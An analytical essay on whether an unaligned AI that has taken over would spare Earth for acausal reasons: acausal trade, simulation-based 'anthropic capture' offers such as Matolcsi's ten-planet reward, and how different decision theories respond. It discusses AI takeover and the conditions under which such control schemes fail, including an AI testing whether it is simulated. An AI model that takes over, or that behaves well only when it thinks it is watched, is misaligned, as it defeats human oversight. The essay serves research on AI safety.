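# What an AI Would Have to Believe, and How It Would Have to Decide, to Act on Acausal Reasons

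## What acausal reasons are and how they might move an AI

An acausal reason is a reason to act that rests on what the act implies about predictions, copies or similar agents, rather than on what the act causes. Most reasons concern an act's effects, as when people water a plant to make it grow. The idea of acausal reasons comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose under uncertainty, and has figured in arguments about artificial intelligence since at least 2007. Some writers argue that an unaligned AI, one whose goals its makers did not intend, might leave humanity alive even after it had taken control of the world and no longer needed anyone's consent. It might do so because of what distant civilisations would predict about it, or because it could not rule out that it was being simulated and observed. Others think the argument fails. Whether it works depends largely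 on what such an AI would believe and how it would decide.

### Newcomb's problem

Discussions of the subject usually begin with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied you, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Nothing you do now can change what the boxes hold.

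Let *a* be the probability that the predictor is right about you, whichever choice you make. The conditional expectation of an act is the average payoff, given that you perform it:

- one-boxing: *a* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000

One-boxing and two-boxing have the same conditional expectation, $500,500, when the predictor's accuracy *a* is 0.5005. One-boxing has the higher expectation at any accuracy above that, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin flip. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expectation is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

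Yet taking both boxes looks plainly better. If the million is in the opaque box, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way you come out $1,000 ahead, and a friend who could see into the opaque box would urge you to take both whatever she saw. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates. Both sides accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether to judge an act by what is probable given that you do it or by what it causes. A one-boxer's reason is acausal, because leaving the $1,000 behind does not cause the million to be in the box.

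The puzzle also includes a sensitivity condition, which is that the other party's behaviour has to depend on what this particular agent would do. If the predictor filled the opaque box regardless of what it expected, two-boxers would find the million as often as one-boxers, and one-boxing would only forgo $1,000. The dependence can be slight (predictive accuracy a twentieth of a percentage point above chance is enough here), but without any dependence there is no acausal reason to one-box.

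### Three routes to an AI

Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has taken over. It can use every planet within reach as raw material, and it is deciding whether to leave Earth to humans. Its goal stays fixed, so the only open question is how it reasons. It will spare Earth only if sparing Earth goes together with more paperclips somewhere else, which could happen in three ways.

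One acausal reason is trade with a distant agent, meaning one that the AI can neither affect nor observe, such as a civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon. That civilisation might care about people in our position, work out what sorts of AI tend to arise elsewhere, and turn some of its own planets into paperclips if it predicts that the AI would spare humanity. The AI spares humanity because it predicts that the civilisation will make the paperclips in return. This is called acausal trade, and it resembles Newcomb's problem with planets in place of dollars, except that both sides predict each other.

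Simulation can also give an AI an acausal reason. A civilisation that wants to know what a paperclip maximiser would do might build one inside a simulated world and watch. The AI may have no way to tell whether it is that copy or an AI in base reality, the world that is not a simulation. If it is the copy, sparing the simulated Earth causes the operators to reward it, which is ordinary cause and effect. For the AI in base reality, the reason is acausal. Nobody is testing it or will reward it, but it spares the real Earth because it cannot distinguish its situation from the copy's.

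Correlation between AIs' decisions can give an AI an acausal reason to act even if no one rewards or simulates it. In a universe with many AIs that reason similarly but differ in goals and power, the paperclip maximiser might have humans at its mercy here, while a stronger AI far away has a small paperclip maker at its mercy. If both use the same reasoning to decide how to treat weaker parties, then the maximiser's decision to spare Earth is evidence that the stronger AI spares the paperclip maker. The more alike the two reasoners are, the stronger this evidence is.

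### Where the idea came from

In 2007, Rolf Nelson brought the simulation version to SL4, an early mailing list on advanced AI. He asked readers to picture a rogue AI in 2040 that was about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places. He proposed deterring it with a public promise, made that year. If humanity got a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue, with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy up to the moment of decision. If the copy moved against humanity, he would shut it down before it could finish the calculation. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish. The real rogue, having read the promise on the internet, could not be sure whether it was the original or the copy.

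Nelson continued to develop the idea on a blog. In November 2007 he proposed an "Open Promise" to carry out whichever promise of this kind a future AI judged best, provided that it used no more than about 0.00001 of humanity's later resources. He thought the plan's odds were small but not negligible, and he kept a list of ways it could fail, which he revised in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). He also noticed a forerunner in the work of the philosopher Adam Elga, who in 2004 had discussed a Dr. Evil who learns that he may be a duplicate facing punishment. Elga had concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred.

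Nick Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The term refers to influencing an AI through its belief that it may be in a simulation, which leads it to behave in ways it thinks the simulators would reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists anthropic capture among the "capability control methods", alongside boxing the AI in and setting tripwires. This classification is slightly odd, since anthropic capture affects only the AI's reasons for acting and leaves its capabilities intact. Later that year, Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) looked for second-best ways of giving a superintelligence acceptable values, in case the best ones prove too hard. The Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at Oxford, announced the draft as a possible fallback in which the creative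 use of acausal trade might improve the chances of an acceptable outcome.

### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) is the fullest statement of the scheme and the one with definite payoffs. The title is a joke at the expense of sceptics, since Matolcsi says the scheme involves no trick, only people in lucky worlds giving up resources for people in unlucky ones. He supposes that somewhere a civilisation like ours builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of its universe. It uses a small fraction of the resources it gains to simulate societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations only have to fool an AI that is just capable enough to take over its world and has not yet had time to build anything much smarter than itself. If software simulations are not convincing enough, the civilisation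 can use physical planets under a sky of fake stars.

When an unaligned AI takes over in one of these worlds, the operators watch what it does. To pass, it must stop any other dangerous AI from arising and otherwise leave people unharmed. Then it must rewrite its own code so that it can never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever or well informed enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and it fails if it starts testing that question first. An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes so long as it tortures nobody, while one that fails gets at best a server to run on.

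Nelson's rogue AI wanted to complete a calculation, which it could do even inside a simulation. But a simulated paperclip may not be a paperclip at all, so a paperclip maximiser needs a reward outside the simulation, such as real planets.

The young AI reasons that by sparing Earth, it would lose one planet if it is in base reality but gain ten if it is in one of the simulations. Even if it is in base reality, it can bind itself to sparing Earth and then take the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will grow steadily more confident that no one is simulating anything so large, but its earlier commitment will still protect Earth.

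Matolcsi would also adjust the reward according to what the AI does. He would subtract from the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI kills while taking over, give two for leaving some human population permanently alive and free, and add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants do not mind. He designs the offer so that the AI would never be worse off for having come into existence, partly on moral grounds and partly so that the offer does not count as a threat, which a sufficiently sophisticated agent might ignore on principle.

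### When sparing Earth pays

Let *p* be the probability, by the AI's own lights, that it is in a simulation whose operators reward sparing, and *q* the probability that it is in base reality. Let *R* be the reward and *C* the cost, both in planets' worth of paperclips. Sparing Earth yields more expected paperclips than destroying it if

*p* × *R* > *q* × *C*.

With ten planets against one, *p* has to be more than a tenth of *q*. If these are the only two possibilities, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. At even odds, the AI's expected gain is five planets and its expected loss is half a planet. Any remaining probability belongs to simulations whose operators don't care what happens to Earth, and these don't affect the comparison. Rival simulators who reward the *destruction* of Earth would change it, and they are one of the main worries about the scheme.

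The formula also assumes that each extra planet is worth the same to the AI, however many it already has. This makes the paperclip maximiser fairly hard to persuade. An AI that cared only about its own survival should be much easier to persuade, because it would gain very little from one more planet and lose a great deal if the operators switched it off.

Matolcsi calls the number ten made up. He notes that an AI that simply maximises expected paperclips would value a million simulations offering ten planets each the same as one simulation offering ten million. The operators can therefore compensate for a low chance of success at alignment by running more simulations or offering more planets in each, unless the chance is astronomically low.

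Sparing Earth could require the AI to give up more than one planet. A hurried AI might want to use Earth as its first factory, ruining it in the process, and going without that factory would delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, and ten planets would not come close to compensating for that. He replies that three galaxies are only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, and that even with rival alien civilisations closing in, a year's delay would lose at most one part in a hundred million, which the operators could compensate. The AI could also build its factories on Mars, and would probably want to spend some time thinking before it launched anything irreversible. This seems a fair answer so long as the delay is short and the operators control a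 universe of comparable size. But the AI must then be compensated for more than a single planet, by an amount that grows with its impatience. The answer fails for an AI that values every fraction of the cosmos equally and for which even a tiny change of plan carries a significant minimum loss or risk, a case Nelson had already listed in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*.

The people who hand over the planets give up ten in the world they won to save one in a world they lost. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad trade for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare and does not mind where it occurs. He would make it anyway, because he does not want his friends and their children to die. Commenters on his post doubted that anyone today can bind the people who would eventually have to hand over the planets, and an AI that shared this doubt would have to lower *p*.

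### What has to be true of the AI

A favourable sum can move an AI only if the AI has a decision theory on which the sum counts as a reason. The AI also needs beliefs about where it is and about who rewards what. Its conclusion must then survive further learning, and any rewrite of its own code, for long enough to do some good. Nelson's lists of failures include examples of most of these conditions not being met: an AI that has a policy of ignoring all such offers because it regards them as coercion, an AI with a built-in axiom that its world is real, and an AI for which other simulation arguments far outweigh this one.

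The routes differ in what they require. In the table, "causal decision theory" means the view that an agent should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value.

| Route | Decision theory | Belief about its location | Belief about rewards | What has to stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Must give weight to what the act implies about a prediction; causal decision theory does not | None: the AI may be certain that it is in base reality | A distant agent exists, predicts this AI, and pays only if it expects Earth to survive | The willingness to give up a planet for a payment the AI will never see |
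| Simulation | Causal decision theory can be enough while the AI is unsure where it is | A fair probability of being in a simulation | The operators reward sparing Earth, and not something else | The commitment, once the AI concludes that it is in base reality |
| Correlation | Must treat the AI's choice as evidence about similar agents' choices, or as linked to them | None about simulations | No payer, but similar agents whose choices affect the number of paperclips | The link between the choices, as the AI learns more about itself and the others |

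Matolcsi regards his proposal as basically the same as acausal trade, described in a less confusing way. One commenter agreed about the trade but dismissed the mass simulations as a distraction, because an ideal reasoner would respond to how much it was offered, not to how many copies of it existed. Matolcsi accepted this for ideal reasoners, but he thought his critics were oddly confident that the first AI to take over would be one. He saw a decent chance that it would follow something like causal decision theory, in which case the simulations might be the only part of the offer that influenced it.

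## Which decision theories respond to acausal reasons

Philosophers have mostly argued over two decision theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Writers on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, have added functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), partly with programs in mind whose code others can copy or predict. An agent that follows any of the four works out the same kind of sum for each option and picks the option with the largest:

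value of act *a* = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, and U(*o*) measures how much the agent wants that outcome. For the paperclip maximiser, U(*o*) is the number of paperclips in *o*. The theories differ on how an agent should read the word "if".

### What each theory holds fixed

EDT agents read it as ordinary conditional probability. If *x* is everything the agent has observed, then

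EDT: P(*o* if *a*) = P(*o* | *x*, *a*)

To evaluate an act *a*, an EDT agent imagines learning that it will perform *a*, revises its other beliefs to fit, and asks how good that news would be. It holds only its observations fixed, so its beliefs about anything that correlates with the act can change, including events in the past or beyond the cosmic horizon.

A CDT agent lets only the effects of the act shift. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write this with the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

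CDT: P(*o* if *a*) = P(*o* | *x*, do(*a*))

To apply do(*a*), the agent sets its act to *a* in its model of the world, recalculates whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged. The philosopher James Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) gives an equivalent formula that doesn't need Pearl's graphs. The value of an act *A* is Σ P(*K*) × u(*A*, *K*), where each *K* is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The probability of each *K* stays the same whichever act the agent is considering.

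FDT keeps this machinery but applies it somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function *F*, which takes in observations and returns an act. The agent's body computes that function, but so might a copy, and a predictor might have an accurate model of it. The agent asks what would follow if the function itself returned *a*:

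FDT: P(*o* if *a*) = P(*o* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*))

Everything that depends on the function's output now changes, including other people's predictions, and everything else stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, so will the other, though neither affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one here would not have changed the other's colour. FDT uses the observation *x* to determine which output of the function to vary, whereas EDT and CDT treat it as a fixed fact about the world. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later brought FDT to a peer-reviewed philosophy journal.

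UDT is older. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to put themselves in the place of an AI's decision algorithm. It has its own source code and a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return another string. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the idea out formally. The world consists of a sequence of programs, some of which may run the algorithm. Let *E* be a complete history of what all those programs do. A function *M*, the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability of *E* supposing that the algorithm returns output *Y* on input *X*:

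UDT1: value of *Y* on input *X* = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*)

The sum covers every history, including those in which the algorithm never receives *X* at all.

In a later post Dai corrected a fault in this version. Suppose two copies of the maximiser, numbered 1 and 2, must each choose between two asteroids without communicating, and they get a factory only if they choose different ones. UDT1 considers one input at a time, so copy 1 has to guess what copy 2 is doing. The improved version, UDT1.1, evaluates a whole policy *f*, meaning a rule that assigns an output to every input:

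UDT1.1: value of policy *f* = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

A UDT agent chooses the best policy before it looks at any input, then does what that policy prescribes for the input it gets. Both copies arrive at the same policy (say, that number 1 takes the left asteroid and number 2 the right), and each carries out its part. The agent thus holds fixed its prior, the probabilities it began with. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies, so the two theories are closely related, and people often use "FDT" loosely for the whole family.

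### Newcomb's problem and the copy

In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, an EDT agent compares the expected payoffs conditional on each choice and takes one box. A CDT agent holds fixed the probability that the opaque box is full, so it expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes and does so. An FDT agent reasons that if its decision function returns "one box", the predictor's model of that function probably returned the same. Its expected payoffs therefore match the EDT agent's, and it takes one box. A UDT agent also takes one box, and its policy of not updating on observations makes no difference here because it hasn't observed the box's contents.

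The prisoner's dilemma against a copy replaces the predictor in Newcomb's problem with a second agent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The conditional expectations are the same as in Newcomb's problem, except that the probability that the twin makes the same choice replaces the predictor's accuracy. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out this equivalence in 1979.

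With a perfect twin, EDT, FDT and UDT agents cooperate, because each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A CDT agent reasons that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each.

EDT and FDT agents agree in both cases because the correlation between the agent's act and the other party's behaviour comes entirely from how the agent decides, so conditioning on the act gives the same answer as setting the output of the decision function. They disagree when the correlation has another source. In the traditional example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent who knows only these statistics doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because whether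 they have the lesion doesn't depend on how they decide.

This example is weaker than it looks, because an EDT agent who notices her own craving already has evidence that she has the lesion and learns nothing more by giving in. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend abandoning the lesion problem. But some versions of the defence also make the agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since an agent that already knows its own disposition learns nothing about the prediction by acting on it. So under one of these versions of EDT, a maximiser that understood itself very well might lose its evidential reason to spare Earth.

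Another of their examples seems more troubling for an EDT agent. The agent must take either $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 medical check. If the agent is almost certain that it will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had hit it. So it takes the $1, as it expected. A maximiser that firmly expects to destroy Earth could reason the same way. It might regard sparing Earth as a sign that its hardware was damaged, and a damaged AI's choice would be no evidence about what undamaged AIs do elsewhere.

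### Counterfactual mugging

The third case separates FDT and UDT agents from EDT agents. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, the predictor is asking for the money, and you know all this.

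Paying now causes you to lose $100, so a CDT agent refuses. An EDT agent refuses as well. Given that the coin landed tails, the news that it has paid is simply the news that it is $100 poorer. A UDT agent compares policies by its prior, in which heads and tails still have equal weight:

- pay on tails: ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950
- refuse: $0

It pays. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, the expected value is 5,000*a* − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − *a*) for refusing, so paying is still the better policy if *a* exceeds 50.5%. An FDT agent using the formula above also pays, because it does not treat tails as a fixed fact. An agent that used FDT's idea of dependence but updated on the coin in the ordinary way would refuse.

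The designer of a decision theory must choose what "if" means and whether the agent evaluates its acts before or after taking account of what it has seen. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) separates these two choices and suggests that an updateless form of EDT would work well. Even EDT and CDT agents would agree to pay if someone asked them before the toss, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains.

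The paperclip maximiser can be in the same position. Suppose that humans solved alignment in the heads world and failed in the tails world. In the heads world, humans will give ten planets to the maximiser's cause if they predict that it would have spared Earth in the tails world. The maximiser now knows that it is in the tails world. An updateless maximiser that initially assigned probability *w* to heads spares Earth if 10*w* > 1 − *w*, which again means *w* above one in eleven. An updateful maximiser gains nothing by sparing Earth, provided the heads world does not actually exist.

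*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) motivates the theory partly by the view that every outcome of a random event occurs, in parallel universes. If that is right and the maximiser cares about paperclips in all of them, the humans in the heads world are distant agents who really exist. An ordinary EDT agent could then spare Earth too, because doing so would be evidence that those humans had predicted it and were making paperclips.

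### What follows for trade, simulation and correlation

Suppose the maximiser gives probability *e* to the existence of a distant civilisation that will make ten planets' worth of paperclips if it predicts that Earth survives, and that such predictions are right with probability *a*. If the prediction moves with the maximiser's decision, sparing Earth is worth 10*ea* planets and destroying it is worth 1 + 10*e*(1 − *a*). Sparing comes out ahead when

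10 × *e* × (2*a* − 1) > 1.

If predictions are 90% accurate, *e* has to be more than one in eight, and if they are no better than chance, no offer is large enough. A CDT maximiser does not use this inequality. It gives the distant paperclips some fixed probability, counts them equally under both options, and adds one planet for destroying Earth. For the same reason, it ignores its correlation with similar AIs elsewhere and defects against its twin.

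An EDT maximiser responds to both, but only while its act remains evidence about something it doesn't know. An observation screens off a correlation if the act tells the agent nothing further once the observation is made. This happens in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent takes only the million. It calculates that, against a 99% accurate predictor, the policy of taking one box on seeing both full is worth $990,010 and the policy of taking both is worth $11,000 (assuming it would take both if it found the million-dollar box empty). Likewise, an EDT maximiser that somehow deduced what a distant civilisation had done would stop trading with it, while an FDT or UDT maximiser would continue.

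Even a CDT agent can respond to the possibility that it is in a simulation, because if it is a simulated copy, sparing Earth causes the operators to reward it. The same uncertainty can lead a CDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor works by simulating you, and that you want the original to be rich. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box. If *s* is your probability of being the simulation, you should take one box when *s* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *s*) × $1,000, which happens when *s* is above about 0.1%.

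Whether a copy has reason to help the original depends on what the copy cares about. A simulated person who wanted money only for himself, and whose world would end as soon as he chose, would have no reason to enrich the original. A commenter on one critique of FDT observed that UDT cannot represent this sort of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world, which don't mark anyone as "me". UDT can easily represent the paperclip maximiser's goal, since the maximiser wants paperclips wherever they are.

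A UDT agent also doesn't need to settle whether it is the original or the simulation. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) describes the agent as acting as though it were all its copies at once, as long as they share the same information. The agent picks one policy for both the original and the simulation and adds up the results from each.

The table assumes rewards large enough to cover the loss of a planet and an agent that cares about paperclips everywhere.

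| | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one | Takes one | Takes one |
| Dilemma against a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Trade with a distant agent | Destroys Earth | Spares Earth until it learns what the other agent has done | Spares Earth if the prediction depends on its decision function | Spares Earth if its prior gives the payment enough weight |
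| Simulation | Spares Earth while it may be a copy | Spares Earth while it may be a copy, or while it believes that paid copies exist elsewhere | Spares Earth even when sure that it is in base reality | Spares Earth even when sure that it is in base reality |
| Correlation with other AIs | Destroys Earth | Spares Earth until its act tells it nothing new about them | Spares Earth if they run the same or a linked function | Spares Earth if its policy affects theirs in its model |

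### Paying when the loss is certain

Most academic decision theorists have not accepted FDT, and their main complaint is that an FDT agent will sometimes knowingly take a loss. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option will bring, choose the one that brings the most. He offers a case called Bomb in which an FDT agent violates it. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but you can see a live bomb in it that will burn you slowly to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict your choices again, yet an FDT agent still takes Left and burns to death.

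Abram Demski, who works on this family of theories, defended the FDT agent in comments beneath MacAskill's critique. He argued that the policy of taking Left saves $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. Judged by the prior probabilities, it is therefore the better policy for anyone who would not pay a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid burning. Demski compares objecting after seeing the bomb to a gambler complaining about a sound bet because it lost. He also thinks that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, which this one does by stating the predictor's error rate.

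That answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't give someone looking at the bomb a reason to care about the cases without a bomb, and I doubt that any argument from neutral premises could. Similarly, Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, calls some of its verdicts insane in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) but admits that neither side can prove its intuition to the other.

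The Guaranteed Payoffs objection applies to only some of the routes to sparing Earth. It doesn't apply to a maximiser dealing with a distant civilisation, because that maximiser never knows for certain that nobody is rewarding it. It does apply to a maximiser that has established that it is in base reality and that nobody anywhere will reward it. If that AI still spares Earth, it does so for the sake of a world it knows isn't real.

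Schwarz's Procreation case does not involve ignoring something in plain view. An agent is deciding whether to have children, knowing that it would make her miserable. Her father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents chose to remain childless, she would probably not exist, and she prefers a miserable existence to none. If she follows FDT, she therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in her place stays childless and is happier. One commenter objected that the father's choice needs the same explanation as hers, and so does his own father's, so a family of perfectly reliable FDT agents could never have started. Schwarz replied that he meant the links between generations to be only probable, which removes the contradiction, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

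Much of the disagreement is about what to evaluate. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent each face two full transparent boxes, the CDT agent leaves with $1,000 more, but over a lifetime the FDT agent finds full boxes more often. MacAskill thinks CDT can accommodate both facts if we use it to evaluate characters as well as acts. Defecting may then be the right act even though it is right to become the sort of person who cooperates. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* similarly treats FDT as an account of which commitments an agent should make and keep, without insisting that every act of keeping them is rational. To forecast a maximiser's behaviour, we need to know whether it has such a disposition and would act on it even at a loss; whether doing so counts as "rational" hardly matters.

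### What it would mean for the algorithm to answer differently

An FDT agent asks what would happen if its function returned something else. But a function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If *F*(*x*) is "destroy Earth", then supposing that it is "spare Earth" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 rather than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula works only when given a graph showing what depends on the function's output, and nobody knows how to derive such a graph from observation and experiment. They describe this problem, usually called the problem of logical counterfactuals, as perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

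Schwarz gives three reasons to worry. First, in mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT agents reason about false suppositions as mathematicians do in proofs by contradiction, they can conclude that the opaque box contains a million, that it is empty, and that it contains a round square. Second, an agent that keeps believing the axioms of arithmetic while supposing one of their consequences false no longer has coherent probabilities, which the standard theorems about expected utility assume. Third, it is unclear how far the supposition spreads. If the function would have answered differently in this problem, it might also have answered differently in others, and an agent might then choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act somewhere else.

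MacAskill gives another argument for the first worry. When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which a piece of arithmetic is false, he imagines one with unrecognisable laws of physics and nothing of value in it, which doesn't help him decide which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend reasoning from impossible suppositions by pointing out that mathematicians readily work out what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. An FDT agent also needs only to judge how a predictor's forecast would vary with its own output. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses differently, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares's paper considers a similar idea, in which the agent imagines running a different function. But to get the right answer in Newcomb's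 problem, the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicted its real function had predicted the replacement, which is again an impossible supposition.

UDT doesn't solve this problem either. Its formulas leave the whole problem to the mathematical intuition *M*, and as McAllister remarks, Dai doesn't explain how *M* works. Demski thinks the problem would be damning if some rival theory could avoid it, but he doesn't believe any can. For example, an EDT agent that is a computer program may be able to prove what it will do, after which it cannot condition on doing anything else. Demski points to some progress in logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. So far, it has produced something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to the counterfactuals FDT needs.

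The maximiser may have to decide about Earth without a solution. People can reason about others who are predicting them, so a workable rule of thumb probably exists. But two AIs with different rules of thumb could disagree about whether a distant civilisation's behaviour depends on theirs, and they couldn't use the formulas to determine which of them was right.

### When two systems run the same algorithm

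An FDT agent also has to know which other systems are computing its function. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which systems are. He imagines a foreign calculator that is like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means there what it means here, the foreign machine computes the negative of each sum. If the foreigners use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, it performs the same calculation as ours and writes it differently. The machines are physically the same under both descriptions, and which description is correct depends on how we interpret their displays. If we can interpret systems freely enough, some process in the American economy might also count as running your decision function, and you would have to consider how your choice of box bears on the economy.

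Demski accepts that this is a serious challenge. He replies in part that we need some notion of "the same computation" anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering, if suffering depends on what a brain computes. He also suggests that logical counterfactuals could be subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian, though he grants that less indeterminacy is still better.

For trade, I think MacAskill's point about ordinary prediction is more damaging. A predictor need not run anything like your algorithm. She might go only by where you come from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. An FDT agent would most naturally class this as a mere statistical correlation and take both boxes, even though much of FDT's appeal comes from the idea that one should take one. MacAskill adds that cases range continuously from a brute regularity to a full-blown predictor, so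 at some point a tiny physical change must flip the FDT agent's choice. Demski doesn't see the flip as a problem, since any theory that maximises expected value switches sharply when one option overtakes another. He is also willing to let the agent take both boxes against a very crude predictor, or to count only part of the correlation. For example, if some Scots take two boxes because of a fairy tale they all read as children, then if one of them decided differently, so would the others who read it, but there may be too few of them to change the prediction.

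A civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon cannot scan the maximiser, so it has to predict the maximiser's choice from general theory and from statistics about the kinds of AI that tend to arise. If it reasons through the maximiser's decision step by step, an FDT maximiser has grounds to respond. If it has only learned that AIs of a certain kind usually spare their makers, it resembles the predictor who checks for Scots, and the FDT maximiser may take the planet. An EDT maximiser would still respond, provided its own choice was evidence about that pattern. The sensitivity condition is therefore stricter for an FDT agent than for an EDT one, and how much stricter depends on the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals.

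### Whether any theory does best in every fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents end up with more of what they want. They admit that no theory can win everywhere, since a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT. They limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand. They say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they acknowledge that "fair" is hard to define precisely.

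*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to construct such a problem for any theory, here called XDT. You may take one of two boxes but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it and nothing if XDT permits it, and you know this. If XDT requires taking the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT requires taking the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty, so someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any XDT agent who might take the opaque one. No predictor examines you, and what you receive depends only on which box you take, so the problem can hardly count as a punishment for holding the wrong theory.

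One reply is that the two agents face different problems. An XDT agent who knows its own theory can work out that it will take the transparent box, while other agents start from different beliefs about themselves. But then, as Skalse points out, CDT and EDT agents who know their own theories also face different versions of Newcomb's problem, so comparing them no longer supports one-boxing. He also considers the reply that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other. That is defensible, but it oddly implies that the rational act in the same situation depends on which theory you already hold.

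Schwarz finds no neutral meaning for "fair". Defenders of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. Dai has described a seemingly ordinary setting that favors a CDT agent. In a comment on cousin_it's post, thirteen years after it appeared, he imagined a population of FDT-like agents in which one member has mutated into a CDT agent and nobody knows which. Pairs meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. The FDT-like agents cooperate because they are probably facing one another, while the mutant defects and does better than any of them. The mutant should avoid becoming like the rest, and Dai asked how we could be sure that we are not in its position.

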